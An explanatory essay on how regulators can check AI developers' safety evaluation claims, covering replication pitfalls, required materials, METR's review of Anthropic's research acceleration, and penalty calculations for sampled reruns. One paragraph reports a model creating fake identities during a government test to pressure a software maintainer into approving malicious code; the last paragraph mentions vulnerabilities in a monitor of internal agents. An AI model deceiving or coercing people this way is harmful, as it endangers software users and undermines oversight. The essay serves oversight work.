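Developers sometimes cause discrepancies without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues list problems that evaluators meet in practice:

- rate limits so low that a test cannot finish
- bugs in the API that appear only after hours of running
- very large, slow models that exceed the time the server allows for a response
- new reasoning settings that arrive without warning
- weaker or quantized copies that a provider swaps in when its servers are overloaded
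- model updates partway through a test, which make the earlier results useless

Short testing windows before launch make all of these problems worse. One run of the agent test above takes about three and a half days. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a regulator with that little time could not complete a second run if an API bug ruined the first on its third day. Brundage and colleagues report that windows rarely exceed a few weeks, whereas certification in aviation or nuclear safety takes months. Charnock and colleagues add that a longer window lets evaluators debug and rerun their tests, which should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

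Regulators should therefore be slow to accuse a developer over a failed replication. They should be just as wary of a developer that blames every discrepancy on settings, since outsiders cannot refute this unless they know the settings.

### What the developer has to hand over

Public reports often omit so much of the method that Brundage and colleagues consider independent verification nearly impossible. A regulator that wants to repeat a test needs at least the following:

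| What the developer supplies | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, kept available and unchanged | The regulator tests an update and blames the developer for the difference |
| Settings, including temperature, reasoning effort, token limits and attempts per task | The regulator gives the model less time or fewer tries |
| Every prompt, including the standing instructions | A small change in wording alters the answers |
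| The tools and software environment, for agent tests | The agent fails because a program is missing |
| Transcripts of all runs, including discarded ones | Nobody can tell whether the published run was the best of many |
| The grading code and any instructions to human graders | The two sides count different things as failures |

With these materials, the regulator can look for the source of a disagreement in stages. It first runs the developer's grading code on the developer's transcripts. This should reproduce the published figure exactly if the grader is an ordinary program, and closely if it is another model. A large mismatch means someone miscounted or the materials are not the ones behind the claim. Next, the regulator queries the model with the original prompts and settings. If the result still agrees, the regulator can substitute its own grader, then its own prompts, and see which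 substitution changes the result.

The regulator also needs to know which variant of the model the developer tested, because a version with its refusals trained away will behave differently from the one on sale. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. A checklist takes little effort and is worth copying, but METR had to take the answers on trust, whereas a regulator could make false answers an offence.

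### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows how an outsider can check a claim that nobody could replicate. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). To replicate that result, a regulator would need an otherwise identical company that did its research without AI.

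METR had already found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Anthropic also relied on internal tests and monitoring that it did not publish, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

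METR had much more information for the new assessment. From August 12 to October 29, its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, studied internal benchmark scores and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models or ask to.

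They also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speed-up at just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold the company had set.

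METR made its own estimate using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic could have published only the 1.9 figure without lying, and readers would not have known how much it depended on the analyst's choices.

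Interviews and staff polls provided evidence that could not be obtained from the scores, though some of it was weak. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The company as a whole could still be moving only twice as fast. If AI sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

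The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose that it had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Earlier that year, METR had assessed the risk that AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company redacted anything important to that report's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

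Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival could learn something from a precise account of what speeds up research. Anthropic had warned in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it could not publish details of its computing and training. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But the company also had a commercial interest in how the findings looked, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

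A regulator could read the redacted evidence without publishing it, which would address most of the objection about rivals. It could also insist that a developer complete an assessment. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion and could not compel the company to continue.

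Even with full access, people could have disagreed about the findings, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff did not all agree on the estimate of two. One staff member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

### Government tests beside the developers' own

AISI and CAISI have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get. But government and developer results rarely serve as a check on each other. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside evaluators mostly take new measurements and seldom confirm particular claims, partly because companies' claims are often too vague. For example, if a developer says only that its safeguards are effective, no test result could clearly disprove the claim.

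A difference between two separate tests is also hard to explain. Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 40% of hacking tasks, while a government institute finds 55%. The institute's tasks may be easier, or its staff may be better at getting the model to perform. They could find out which by each running both sets of tasks on the same version of the model. If both get 40% on the developer's tasks and 55% on the institute's, the difference comes from the tasks. If the institute gets 55% on the developer's tasks too, the developer has probably understated what its model can do.

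Government tests can also produce incidents that nobody would want to repeat. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says its Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during an AISI test and used them to pressure a real person who maintained software on GitHub into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have not found evidence of real-world harm. A single incident like this shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it would. To learn more, a regulator would do better to read the transcripts and build a sealed copy of the scenario than to run the original again. Such comparisons have become harder for the public to make since officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

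### How large a penalty sampling requires

A regulator does not have to rerun every test if the developer cannot predict which ones it will choose. Let *q* be the share of claims that the regulator reruns at random, *d* the chance that a rerun exposes a false claim, *F* the penalty and *g* what the developer gains from overstating its result. Overstating does not pay when

*q* × *d* × *F* > *g*

If the regulator reruns 10% of claims and catches 80% of the false ones it checks, a false claim has an 8% chance of being caught. To make false claims unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed 12.5 times the gain, or €250 million for a claim worth €20 million to the developer. If the developer also loses the gain when caught, the penalty need only exceed 11.5 times the gain.

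The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, which at these odds would deter gains of up to €48 million. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would deter gains of up to $80,000, or about two minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The calculation is useful for setting a minimum penalty, but the 80% is optimistic for the cheating that is easiest to hide. In the earlier example, the model gives forbidden answers 2.8% of the time, but the developer publishes the best of ten runs, 2.0%. A regulator that sends 1,000 prompts and applies the usual test for a significant difference would catch this only about one time in nine, and the penalty would have to exceed about 90 times the gain. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of detection rises only to about one in five, because the developer's result comes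 from just 1,000 prompts and could plausibly be that low by luck. The regulator could detect the cheating immediately from the records of the other nine runs, but a developer could hide or forge them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits in other industries have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

Large penalties also fall on honest companies whose results fail to replicate by chance. If an honest developer makes 40 claims a year and the regulator reruns four, a 5% false alarm rate would lead to a wrongful fine about once every five years. With a fine of €250 million, that would cost the developer an average of €50 million a year. Confirming each failure with a second rerun, as with monitoring alarms, would cut wrongful fines to about one a century. But the regulator would miss more false claims, so the penalty would have to rise to 15.6 times the gain from a false claim.

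Developers will also notice which claims a regulator has the resources to check. If the regulator checks only a sample of benchmark results, a dishonest company can report those accurately and exaggerate the results of its human trials. Random selection deters lying only if it covers every kind of evidence and the regulator has some way to check each kind.

The threat of a fine can reduce sincere mistakes only by making companies more careful. Anthropic had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, so it could not have weighed the risk of a fine for lying about it. The formula also treats every claim as either true or false. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was arguably true when the company's central estimate was just under two, and METR suggested only that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Fining a company for uninformative wording would be difficult, and requiring it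 to publish its central estimate with a range would probably work better.

### Evidence to re-analyse or inspect instead

Regulators should rerun automated benchmarks routinely, and agent tests when they have enough time, because reruns take few resources compared with the value of catching an error. They should also ask for the transcripts, which can show how the developer arrived at its results, since a rerun only gives another measurement of the model.

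For human trials, re-analyzing the developer's data is usually a better use of money than running a new trial. The regulator could review the protocol before the trial, visit while it is running, as FDA inspectors visit hospitals, and recompute the results from the raw data. A new trial makes sense when an important decision depends on the answer and the first trial was too small to give it. The new trial should be larger and use current models.

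A regulator can replay the developer's successful red-teaming attacks to check whether a fix has worked, but it should use different experts to look for new ones. If those experts find none, that should count for little unless they had as much time and access as a serious attacker would.

To check claims about a company's conduct, inspectors need to read its records, interview staff and test the controls it describes. METR and Redwood Research did some of this at OpenAI in a three-week exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system that had monitored the company's internal AI agents up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. An inspector with a right to return could try to exploit the same vulnerabilities in the patched system, and rerunning that test would take little effort.
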